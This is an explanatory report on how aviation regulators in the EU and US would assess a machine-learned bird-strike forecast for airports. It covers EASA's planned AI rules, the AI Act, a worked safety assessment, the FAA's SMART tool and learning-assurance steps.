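Equipment installed in an aircraft is part of its certified design. EASA approves it under Regulation (EU) 748/2012, and the FAA under 14 CFR part 21 and design standards such as part 25, which covers airliners. A company other than the manufacturer usually needs a supplemental type certificate to add the equipment to an existing type of aircraft.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that AI equipment must perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be recertified before it can carry the new system. The amount of work depends on the system's development assurance level. According to The Air Current, the levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no safety effect.

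An airline has little reason to go through this approval route for a map it could show on a tablet. The route would matter if a forecast fed directly into the aircraft's systems, for example to propose a different climb.

### In an air force

The Basic Regulation excludes military flying and the airports and air traffic services that the military runs. National defence authorities decide for themselves which tools to use, which is how the Dutch air force came to use FlySafe and the US Air Force came to use AHAS. EU countries must still ensure that military airports open to public use are as safe as the civil rules would make them.

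A military decision does not apply to a civil airport. The airport could cite years of FlySafe use as experience, but its own authority would still need to see evidence for the civil use.

The table gives the main route for each use.

| Where people use the forecast | Who decides | Main rule | Form of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport wildlife control, EU | Airport operator, under the national aviation authority's oversight | Regulation (EU) 139/2014, which puts ICAO Annex 14 into EU law | Safety assessment of the change, and prior approval if the change is significant |
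| Airport wildlife control, US | FAA | 14 CFR 139.337 | Approval of the wildlife hazard management plan |
| Control tower, EU | National aviation authority for the change, EASA for certified equipment | Regulations (EU) 2017/373, 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | Notification, with approval if the authority reviews the change, plus a certificate, declaration or statement for the equipment |
| Control tower, US | FAA | FAA safety management system and orders to controllers | Internal acceptance of the risk |
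| Airline, EU | Airline, under its national authority or EASA | Regulation (EU) 965/2012 | Airline's own risk management at the planning desk, operational approval for a type B tablet application |
| Airline, US | Airline, under the FAA | 14 CFR parts 5 and 121, with guidance in AC 120-76 | Airline's own risk management at the planning desk, operations specifications for tablets |
| Installed in the aircraft | EASA or FAA | Regulation (EU) 748/2012, or 14 CFR parts 21 and 25 for airliners | Certification of the design |
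| Air force | National military authority | National military rules | Military approval or order |

### EASA's planned rules on machine learning

None of these rules explains how to judge a model that has learned from data. EASA is working on this in rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into four parts:

1. Propose a framework for trustworthy AI in aviation.
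2. Write general means of compliance and guidance to go with it.
3. Adapt the rules for the areas of aviation named in Article 108 of the EU's AI Act.
4. Adapt the rules for "other affected domains", with aerodromes as the example.

EASA intends to amend all the EU regulations in the table above, including the one on aerodromes, so the amendments would eventually apply to every civil use of a bird forecast.

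The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA published for comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), it applies to AI that helps people or shares tasks with them, and its general standards cover assurance, ethics and human factors. The comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the agency's responses to the comments as outstanding.

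A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general standards to each area of aviation. It had not appeared by September either. It matters more for bird forecasts because it should show what an airport or airline would have to do. EASA would then have to consult on it, and the Commission would have to adopt any change to its own regulations, so binding rules on machine learning at airports are probably more than a year away.

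In the meantime, EASA's most detailed guidance is in its concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them, and RMT.0742 builds on it. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts; and advanced automation, where a human may be remote or absent. These additions don't apply to a bird forecast trained on radar records when people make the decisions, so a developer can work from Issue 02.

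The concept papers have no legal force. A developer who follows one gets a good idea of what EASA is likely to want, but no guarantee that an authority will accept the result.

### What the EU AI Act changes

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Their developers must manage risks, control data quality, document and log what the system does, provide for human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. A bird forecast for crewed aircraft does not appear to be high-risk under the Act.

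A system falls into this category if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or if its use appears in Annex III. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the Basic Regulation in Annex I only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and their equipment. Annex III includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not list airports or air traffic control.

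The Act affects crewed aviation indirectly, through future aviation rules. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules about AI systems that are safety components. The original amendments covered six articles, on airworthiness, air traffic services and unmanned aircraft (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). They did not cover airports or airline operations, where a bird forecast would probably be used first.

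The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, closed this gap. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the aviation changes as minor and meant to make the high-risk requirements apply consistently across civil aviation. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and Article 108 began to apply the same day.

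The Omnibus adds the same paragraph to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording and notes that the law's preamble calls this a "technical correction". The change is substantive for bird forecasts because future EU rules on AI at airports now have to reflect the AI Act. EASA's terms of reference still treat aerodromes as a separate group outside Article 108, although their legal position is now much the same as that of the other areas.

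The duty binds the Commission, so an airport has nothing to comply with until the Commission adopts a new rule. The phrase "taking into account" also leaves room to adapt the requirements to aviation. According to the preamble, the change should not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and ways of assessing conformity.

The duty is also limited to safety components. The amended Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that systems used only for convenience, automation, optimisation or quality control do not qualify, unless their failure creates such risks.

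The example airport would have a weak case if it argued that its tool only optimises staff rosters, because the rosters are meant to prevent bird strikes. It could argue more plausibly that a stand-alone forecast on a website is not a component of anything. The definition does not settle this, but the Commission or EASA could do so when they write the rules for airports.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. These dates make no difference to a bird forecast that is outside both annexes. The Act's general duties can still apply, because a model that produces predictions from weather data fits the Act's definition of an AI system. The most relevant is the AI literacy duty, which requires organisations to take steps so that their staff understand the AI systems they use.

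A forecast that only an air force uses is exempt from the whole Act, because the Act excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that sold the same forecast to a civil airport could not rely on the exemption for that sale.

None of these changes applies automatically in Britain, which kept its own version of the Basic Regulation after leaving the EU. *The Aviation Safety (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* gave the British government the Commission's power to make rules for aerodromes.

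### The unfinished industry standard

Regulators often leave the technical detail to industry standards. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are jointly writing the one for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It is still unpublished, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

That date could slip again. EUROCAE earlier gave the end of 2025 as the target. In August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026. It was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026.

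SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, says the first issue of the standard will cover equipment in aircraft and in air traffic services. The model must be trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and it must be frozen, which means it does not change in service until a new version is released. The first issue goes no higher than development assurance level C, or its equivalents for air traffic equipment. Level C is for functions whose failure would be major but not hazardous or catastrophic. The first issue does not cover human factors or information security.

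Most of the bird forecasts described earlier could meet the conditions on the model. Their developers trained them on past radar measurements, and the models stay the same until someone retrains them. A tool that updated itself every night with new radar data would not meet the conditions.

The restriction to aircraft and air traffic equipment is more of a problem, because it leaves out the wildlife office. The example airport could still use the standard voluntarily to organise its evidence, but its authority would not have to accept that. Even in the areas it covers, an industry standard can serve as a means of compliance only if the regulator accepts it, as The Air Current notes.

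### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA published Version I of its roadmap in 2024. It contains principles and planned work rather than requirements. It mainly covers AI in aircraft and in-flight operations, and does not cover wildlife control on the ground.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI in aircraft, but not its guidance on software. In conventional development, engineers break down a requirement for the aircraft into smaller requirements and trace each part of the software back to them. They can't trace a network's thousands of learned weights back to the original requirement in this way, so an applicant needs another way to show that the system does what it should. Research on systems that keep learning in use is at an earlier stage, and the FAA suggests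 that these systems may need new regulations.

For now the FAA handles AI projects through issue papers that it adapts to each project. This gives developers some flexibility but makes it hard to know in advance how much evidence will be enough. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty keeps products off the market. It prefers to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, which favours a forecast that only advises people over one that controls anything.

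The roadmap cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The FAA's authority over aviation safety does not depend on that order. The agency has continued to hold technical meetings with industry, including the one in August 2025 where the standards committee presented its draft. No FAA regulation specific to machine learning appears to have followed.

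### What binds anyone today

The only binding rules for someone who wants to use a bird forecast today are the general aviation rules in the first table, along with the AI Act's general duties in the EU. The documents that deal with machine learning in aviation have this status:

| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 108 and the aviation part of the Omnibus | In force, applying since 27 July 2026 | The European Commission, when it writes new aviation rules |
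| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal from November 2025, with EASA's responses to comments outstanding in September 2026 | Nobody |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026, still to come in September | Nobody |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance from March 2024 | Nobody |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft from June 2026 | Nobody |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Nobody |
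| FAA roadmap | Plan from 2024 | Nobody outside the FAA |

An authority can still ask hard questions about a learned model, because the general rules already require evidence that a change is safe. It can draw many of them from the drafts. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends asking applicants to describe the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring after introduction before discussing the approval route. The example airport could prepare these answers now, starting with a written statement of which decisions the "high" and "normal" labels may influence.

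## How much evidence is needed if the forecast is only advice?

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much people rely on the forecast. An advisory tool can still weaken an airport's existing protection if staff become less watchful when it shows "normal".

In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA also wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". The paper describes how EASA thinks a framework should work and is not a rule in force.

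### EASA's four levels of AI

EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels by how the system and its users divide the work. The same bird model could fall into any of them. EASA has not classified bird forecasts, so the examples in the right-hand column are inferences.

| Level | What the AI does | Version of the bird tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information automatically, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Removes rain from old radar records and stores the bird counts in an archive |
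| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Prints "high" or "normal", and the wildlife manager decides how many staff to put on |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sends out patrols itself, and a duty manager can cancel them |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Holds departures itself, and nobody checks each hold |

The example airport's tool is at level 1. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 divides this level into 1A, where the AI only adds to what a person knows, and 1B, where it helps the person choose what to do. A bare "high" label is closer to 1A, while a message such as "send two extra patrols at 22:00" would be 1B.

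The level does not show how much harm an error could do. A level 2 tool that sends out extra patrols can waste staff time, but it is unlikely to endanger an aircraft. A level 1 tool that gives bad advice about whether to abandon an approach could be far more dangerous. An authority therefore can't use the level alone to decide how much evidence to require.

A tool can also move up a level without any change to the software. If the wildlife manager has followed every label for two years and no longer thinks about them, the tool is in effect setting the roster. EASA warns that people may trust AI output too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

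### Can anyone check a forecast before acting on it?

EASA's paper also proposes a test for whether an AI tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification, which means formal evidence that people can trust the tool for a particular job. The tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

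Some tools are easy to check. If a program copies handwritten strike reports into a database and a clerk compares every entry with the original, the clerk will catch the program's mistakes. A forecast is harder to check because it describes something that hasn't happened yet. Nobody can verify at six in the evening that bird density will be normal at two in the morning.

The airport could compare the forecast with a second one, but both may well use the same weather data and make the same mistake. A human expert is a better check, though not a fully independent one. The Dutch ornithologists who identified more peak nights than the model also used weather forecasts.

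A bird radar can show whether each label was right once its hour arrives, but by then it is too late to change the roster. Without a radar, staff are also less likely to notice a wrong "normal" label than a wrong "high" one. They are outside after a "high" label and may see that there are few birds, but on a night with fewer patrols after a "normal" label, nobody may be there to see that there are many.

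Under EASA's test, the evidence needed can differ between the tool's two labels. Adding patrols when the label is "high" needs little evidence, because the usual patrols continue either way. But removing patrols when the label is "normal" means relying on an output that nobody has verified, so the tool would need qualification for that use.

### A safety assessment for the example airport

This section uses the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) as a reference for rating the harm a wrong forecast could do. The manual applies where the agency's Air Traffic Organization accepts the risk. Other parts of the FAA use a different order with its own matrices, and a European airport would follow its own procedure.

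An FAA panel rates each credible effect of a failure by severity and likelihood, then uses a matrix to combine the two ratings into a high, medium or low risk. The FAA does not allow a high-risk change to go ahead. It accepts a medium risk if monitoring and objective evidence confirm the estimate. Even a low risk needs a monitoring plan with at least one measurable target.

There are five severity levels:

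- **Minimal:** little or no effect on the service and no immediate safety consequence.
- **Minor:** someone has to act, but has ample time or distance to avoid an accident.
- **Major:** an accident could happen if nobody acts, but people can manage the situation before one becomes imminent.
- **Hazardous:** an accident is imminent without immediate action, or one happens without deaths or substantial damage to the airframe.
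- **Catastrophic:** an accident kills at least one person.

The likelihood bands are rates per operation. The last column converts them for the example airport, with its 200,000 movements a year.

| Likelihood | Rate per operation | At the example airport |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more | 200 or more a year |
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 to 200 a year |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Once in 50 years to twice a year |
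| Extremely remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | Once in 5,000 years to once in 50 years |
| Extremely improbable | Less than 1 in 1 billion | Less than once in 5,000 years |

The assessment takes the tool's performance from the earlier estimate based on FluxRGNN+, in which the tool catches 93 high-density hours a year, misses 82 and gives 52 false warnings. If one of the airport's four damaging strikes a year happened in a high-density hour, a damaging strike would be about 16 times as likely in such an hour as in a normal one. The 82 missed hours would then contain 0.47 damaging strikes a year, or about one every two years.

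In the first version of the assessment, the usual patrols continue whatever the tool prints.

| Failure | Effect | Existing protections | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed warning | Aircraft fly among many birds without extra patrols, and one may lose an engine | Usual patrols, bird reports from pilots and controllers, the other engine | Major | Remote: 0.47 strikes a year |
| False warning | Staff make an unnecessary patrol | Staff see few birds and stand down | Minimal | Frequent: 52 hours a year |
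| Outage | The airport works as it did before it had the tool | Usual patrols | Minimal | Frequent, if the tool is down 1 percent of the time |
| Wrong but believable output | The tool misses whole nights, possibly for weeks | Usual patrols, and a bird radar if the airport has one | Major | Remote, if a month-long fault occurs once in ten years |

The severity ratings follow the manual's examples for weather equipment, which are the closest match. The FAA rates a failure to report adverse weather as major, and rates unavailable weather information and false weather alerts as minimal. A major rating also suits a strike that damages one engine, because the crew can usually fly on the other. Damage to both engines could be hazardous or catastrophic, and the panel would have to rate it separately if such damage is credible.

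#### Why a believable error is worse than an outage

A missed warning is an ordinary forecasting error, and testing should show roughly how often to expect it. A wrong but believable output comes from a fault. For example, the radar feed might freeze and leave the tool printing "normal" every night from old data, so that the screen looks the same as it would on a quiet night.

If a fault of this kind lasts for an autumn month with eight of the year's 22 busy nights, the tool would miss all 64 high-density hours in that month. At one damaging strike per 175 such hours, about 0.37 damaging strikes would be expected in that month. If such a fault occurs once every ten years, the rate is about 2 damaging strikes per 10 million movements, near the bottom of the "remote" band. The frequency of the fault is a guess, though, and the manual lets a panel use expert judgement in such cases only when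 it has exhausted the ways to get data.

An outage is safer than a misleading forecast because people know that they have no forecast. In the manual's examples for landing guidance, losing the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway in cloud has minimal severity, because the crew breaks off the approach. A beam that misleads the crew about their height is catastrophic, because they may fly into the ground.

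#### Which protections count

The FAA counts a protection as a control only if it is already in operation and there is evidence that it works. A planned training course for wildlife staff doesn't count yet, and neither does an alarm the supplier promises for the next version. The usual patrols count if the airport has evidence that they reduce strikes.

With those patrols in place, the tool does not cause the 0.47 strikes a year in the missed hours, because they already happen without a forecast. The rating for a missed warning is therefore conservative, and the tool would add strikes only if people became less careful because of it.

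The rating also depends on how many operations the panel divides the strikes by. The manual calls for the number of operations in which the effect could occur. This could mean all 200,000 movements, because the tool labels every hour. The rate for 0.47 strikes is then about 2 per million, or "remote". It could also mean only the movements in the 82 missed hours, which total at most about 1,900 because traffic is lighter at night. The rate is then at least 2.5 per 10,000, or "probable". Both readings are defensible, so the panel should choose one before calculating the rate.

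### What happens when "normal" means fewer patrols

The second version of the assessment changes only what staff do after a "normal" label. It needs two more invented assumptions: that the usual patrols prevent half of the damaging strikes that would otherwise happen, and that extra patrols prevent half of the remaining strikes in hours with a correct warning. The second assumption is generous, because many birds migrating at night fly too high for patrols to reach.

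| What the airport does | Change in damaging strikes per year |
|---|---|
| Adds patrols for "high" and changes nothing for "normal" | 0.27 fewer |
| Adds patrols for "high" and trims them for "normal", so that strikes in those hours rise by 10 percent | 0.08 more |
| Adds patrols for "high" and stops them for "normal", so that strikes in those hours double | 3.2 more |
| Does the same with a perfect forecast | 2.5 more |

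In the last row, three of the airport's four damaging strikes happen in hours of normal density, because there are so many of those hours. Even if a forecast labelled every one of those hours correctly, an airport that stopped its patrols during them would have many more strikes. The label describes how many birds are in the air, not whether it is safe to stop looking for them.

The extra patrols prevent roughly one damaging strike every four years, but even a small cut in patrols can cancel that benefit. If the cut raised strikes in "normal" hours by only 8 percent, the airport would lose the entire benefit. An airport that cut only its night patrols would lose less, but it would still have to show how much.

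The matrix puts four damaging strikes a year and more than seven in the same "probable" band, which at this airport runs from 2 to 200, so the panel would do better to compare the expected number of strikes directly.

The rare, severe effects could change the result more. Under the manual, an effect is credible if people can reasonably expect it within about 30 years. Over that period, the missed hours would have about 14 damaging strikes with the usual patrols. If the airport stopped patrols in every "normal" hour, those hours would have about 207. In US records, about 3 percent of bird strikes that damaged an engine damaged two. Even if every damaging strike damaged an engine, probably fewer than one of the 14 would damage two, compared with nearly seven of the 207. Most such flights would still land safely, but if patrols stopped, a panel could no longer easily dismiss a fatal accident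 as not credible.

If controllers or airlines pass the label on, pilots who have read "normal" may also look less carefully for birds before take-off and take longer to recognise a strike. A wrong label would then weaken the patrols and the crew's watchfulness at the same time. The FAA calls a single fault that makes several parts of a system fail a common cause failure, and it treats any catastrophic effect of such a failure as high risk, even if that effect is extremely improbable. A panel could reasonably put a wrong label in this category, and the change could then not go ahead until the airport had restored an independent protection.

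False warnings also become more serious when people take stronger action in response. Of the tool's 145 warnings a year, 52 would be false, which wildlife staff can tolerate. But if controllers held departures for every "high" label, the 52 hours of false warnings could delay up to about 1,200 movements a year, and the tower would soon be under pressure to ignore the tool. Ignoring a "high" label gives no more protection than if the tool had missed the birds.

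The airport could start with modest evidence if the tool only adds patrols, mainly that its warnings are useful and that staff keep up their usual work. To remove patrols, the airport would have to show that strikes don't increase in the hours when patrols are cut, which could take a very long time with only four damaging strikes a year.

### Is a bird forecast just another weather forecast?

A supplier might object that this is too much work for a forecast, because airlines and airports already use weather forecasts without aviation authorities approving each new weather model. ICAO's Annex 3, the standard for weather services, requires countries to ensure that their meteorological authority runs a quality system, and it recommends one based on the ISO 9000 standards. Under such a system, the provider has to control its procedures, train its staff and check its products. Bird forecasts use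 similar radars and models, and in the Netherlands the weather service runs the bird forecast.

The comparison is partly valid, because both kinds of forecast are uncertain and in both cases someone else makes the decision. A quality system would catch many ordinary problems in a bird forecast, such as a missing radar feed or an undocumented software change. For a tool that only adds patrols, a quality system may be most of what an authority needs.

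But weather forecasting has other protections that bird forecasting lacks. Airports measure wind, visibility and cloud around the clock, so a weather service can compare its forecasts with what happened thousands of times a year. An airport without a bird radar has almost nothing to compare a bird forecast with.

The rules for flying also allow for wrong weather forecasts. Airliners carry reserve fuel, which is often enough to reach another airport, and crews get the measured weather before they land. If fog arrives two hours early, they find out and land elsewhere. But if a bird forecast is wrongly labeled "normal", the crew may learn about the birds only when it sees them or hits them.

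Weather information also requires safety assessment. FAA panels must assess weather radars and wind-shear alerts, and the agency's rating for missed adverse weather is as severe as the rating used here for missed birds. In the EU, weather providers need a certificate under Regulation (EU) 2017/373. When a provider changes its systems, it has to show that the service will still perform as specified, and the air traffic service provider has to assess how the change affects flight safety.

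Routine weather forecasting now uses learned models as well. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, and the US weather service introduced its own in December 2025. These are general forecasts, and putting them into operation was not an aviation approval. A certified EU provider that based its airport forecasts on a learned model would presumably have to treat the switch as a change to its system. EASA's planned rules on machine learning may also tighten the treatment of weather forecasts. A supplier who asks for a bird forecast to be treated the same way could then be subject to those rules too.

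### SMART, the FAA's own advisory tool

The FAA's SMART system (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is a current test of how far the "only advice" argument holds. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight schedules and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest other routes or departure times. The FAA gave the start-up Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

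Recommendations from SMART, the FAA's AI system, pass through several people. Ortutay and Funk (2026) report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that a team near Washington analyses the data and sends proposals to the FAA's command center, which relays them to controllers for consideration. In June the FAA planned to limit the software at first to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026).

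The system began operating in the Washington area on 21 September 2026. On 10 November the FAA expanded it to the airspace of all 22 US en route control centers. By then it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to FAA figures in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

#### The FAA's position

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the system essentially "dumb AI". Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that the AI does the computation and the human operator decides.

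Advice of this kind would be level 1 on EASA's scale. The FAA's argument is stronger than a bird forecaster's would be. If SMART proposes a poor route, the usual result is lost time and fuel, because controllers can still see the aircraft on radar and keep them apart, but they have no comparable view of most birds.

However, the 180 rerouted flights are not safety evidence. They amount to fewer than four a day over 50 days, and the averages describe savings, not how often a recommendation was wrong or what the system does when its data are bad.

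#### The lawmakers' letters

In a letter dated 9 October and made public on 13 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). One of them, Don Beyer, had said earlier that month that talking with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

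The letter, from Representative Ocasio-Cortez and colleagues (2026), contains many of the questions an authority could ask about a bird forecast. The lawmakers wanted the signed safety risk document, if there was one, and proof of the models' accuracy, including in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked how much weight controllers should give the recommendations, whether staff could override them, and whether anyone recorded the overrides. They noted research showing that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked.

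A White House budget office memorandum sets extra requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and the memorandum lists traffic control systems as an example. A tool that only makes recommendations could still qualify if people routinely act on them. If FAA controllers used a bird forecast, the FAA would face the same question of whether it counts as high-impact.

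The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days around Washington before using it nationwide, but the expansion came after 50 days. In a separate letter on 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. They were concerned that front-line safety staff had little say in developing it and received only limited training.

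On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether SMART's recommendations are good.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They said they had yet to receive "any substantive information proving the system was properly validated" before the expansion, and asked what data the FAA had used for validation and what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. Outsiders can't judge the validation without published documents, though the FAA may still have done it.

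SMART is a poor legal precedent for a bird forecast at an airport, because the FAA can accept the risk of its own tool, while a civil airport has to convince someone else. It is more useful as a warning about timing, since the FAA now faces requests for evidence it could have published before the launch. The lawmakers asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA said it would respond to them directly, and no reply appears to have been made public by 5 December.

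## How must the data be chosen and the model built?

The developer of a bird forecast has to show that the model was trained carefully on suitable data. EASA calls this work learning assurance and sets out its steps in Concept Paper Issue 02. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA list evidence they consider necessary for learned models in aircraft. Neither document is binding.

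### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

In conventional aviation software, every line of code is written to meet a requirement. Suppose the bird tool must print "no forecast" when its radar data are more than 30 minutes old. A programmer writes a line that compares the data's age with 30 minutes, and a tester tries 29, 30 and 31 minutes. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and back. If a line serves no requirement, someone has to justify or delete it.

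The main requirement is that the tool print "high" when bird density will pass a threshold. If the model consists of boosted trees, training produces thousands of small tests, such as whether the temperature at 9 p.m. is above 11.3 °C. The training program, not an engineer, picked 11.3 because it reduced the error on past nights, and a reviewer can't tell whether 12.3 would be a mistake. SAE International and EUROCAE see the same problem in learned models generally.

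Running every line of the program is not much of a test, because the model's behaviour depends on numbers learned from the data. The code that evaluates the trees is a short loop, and one night's forecast can run all of it.

Agogino and colleagues therefore treat the data as a kind of requirement. Each past night is an example of what the tool should do, so leaving out a type of night is like leaving out a requirement, and a wrong bird count is like a wrong requirement. They also note that traceability is easier for inputs that people can measure and name, such as air temperature, than for raw images. A tool that uses wind, temperature, date and bird counts is easier to justify than one that uses whole radar images.

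Conventional methods still cover the rest of the tool, including the code that downloads the weather, converts units and draws the screen.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aviation development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from testing the code to testing the whole system. EASA and Daedalean, a company working on machine-learned landing guidance, developed a W-shaped version in an earlier project and use it in *CoDANN II* (2021). The extra strokes in the middle are for training a model and checking it before engineers turn it into operational software.

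The right-hand column below applies the steps to the bird tool and is an inference.

| Step | What the bird tool's developer would produce |
|---|---|
| System requirements and design | A statement of the intended function and the safety assessment |
| Requirements for the learned component | Numbered requirements, the operational design domain and the data requirements |
| Data management | A dataset with a record of where each hour came from and how the developer cleaned and labelled it |
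| Learning process management | A training plan with the type of model, its settings, the error measure and the rule for stopping |
| Model training | The trained model and a log of every run, including the failures |
| Learning process verification | Results on test data, by season and weather, and a test of small changes to the inputs |
| Model implementation | The frozen operational version and a list of what changed in the conversion |
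| Inference model verification and integration | A comparison of the labels from both versions for the same hours, then tests with the live data feeds |
| Independent data and learning verification | A report by people outside the team who trace sample hours from the raw radar file to the label |
| Verification of the component's requirements | A table that matches each requirement to a test result |
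| Verification of the system requirements | A trial in the wildlife office with the real screens, staff and procedures |

The developer also writes a plan at the start that explains how each step will meet EASA's objectives. EASA expects the developer to go back and forth between the steps many times. For example, if the model did poorly for September, the developer would look for more September data. The depth of the work can vary with the risk, so some of these documents could be a few pages long for a tool that only adds patrols.

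### Writing the requirements

The label "high" needs an exact definition before anyone can train a model to predict it. For the example airport, it could mean an average of at least 40 birds per cubic kilometre during one clock hour, between 150 and 2,000 metres above the ground and within 10 kilometres of the runways. The figure of 40 is an assumption that corresponds to the start of BIRDTAM level 7.

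EASA wants requirements for safety, information security, function, operation and interfaces. Agogino and colleagues recommend checking such requirements for contradictions, with mathematical tools where possible. The bird tool's requirements contain a contradiction that is easy to miss. The tool must label each of the next 24 hours, but it must not print a label based on old radar data. No program can do both when the radar feed fails, so the developer has to add "no forecast" as a third output and change the first requirement to allow it.

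### An operational design domain for the example airport

EASA distinguishes a system's operational domain from its learned model's operational design domain (ODD). The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system operates, here every hour of the year at the airport. The ODD is the range of inputs and conditions in which the model has to work, and for which the developer designed and tested it.

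The ODD is often narrower, but EASA allows it to be wider in a few respects if this improves the model. For instance, the developer could train on data from radars elsewhere that record heavier migration than the airport ever has.

EASA does not prescribe a format for describing the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes tables that list the conditions inside and outside the domain, and gives an example from collision avoidance. The next table takes the same approach for a developer with five years of data from a weather radar 50 kilometres from the airport. All the limits in the table are assumptions.

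| Condition | At the airport | In the ODD | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | All year | 15 February to 31 May, 1 August to 30 November | Too few busy nights in other months |
| Hour | All 24 hours | From one hour after sunset to one hour before sunrise | Insects and low-flying birds make daytime counts unreliable |
| Height band | From the ground up | 150 to 2,000 metres above the ground | The radar beam passes over lower birds |
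| Species groups | Songbirds, ducks, geese, gulls, birds of prey | Night migrants counted together, mostly songbirds | The radar counts do not separate species |
| Weather | Any | No rain within 25 kilometres, wind up to 15 metres per second, −5 to 25 °C | The developer removed rainy hours, and the records contain little beyond the other limits |
| Radar type and status | One weather radar, with outages and upgrades | The same radar and software version as in training, with at least 10 of the last 12 five-minute scans | Another version may count birds differently |
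| Forecast age | Weather forecasts up to a day old | Weather forecast issued in the past 6 hours, for the next 24 hours | The developer trained and tested with forecasts of this age |

The limits can depend on each other. If the records contain plenty of strong winds in November but almost none in May, the wind limit should vary by month.

Agogino and colleagues sort inputs into categories by where they lie relative to the ODD. A developer can use these categories to look for cases that a random sample would probably miss.

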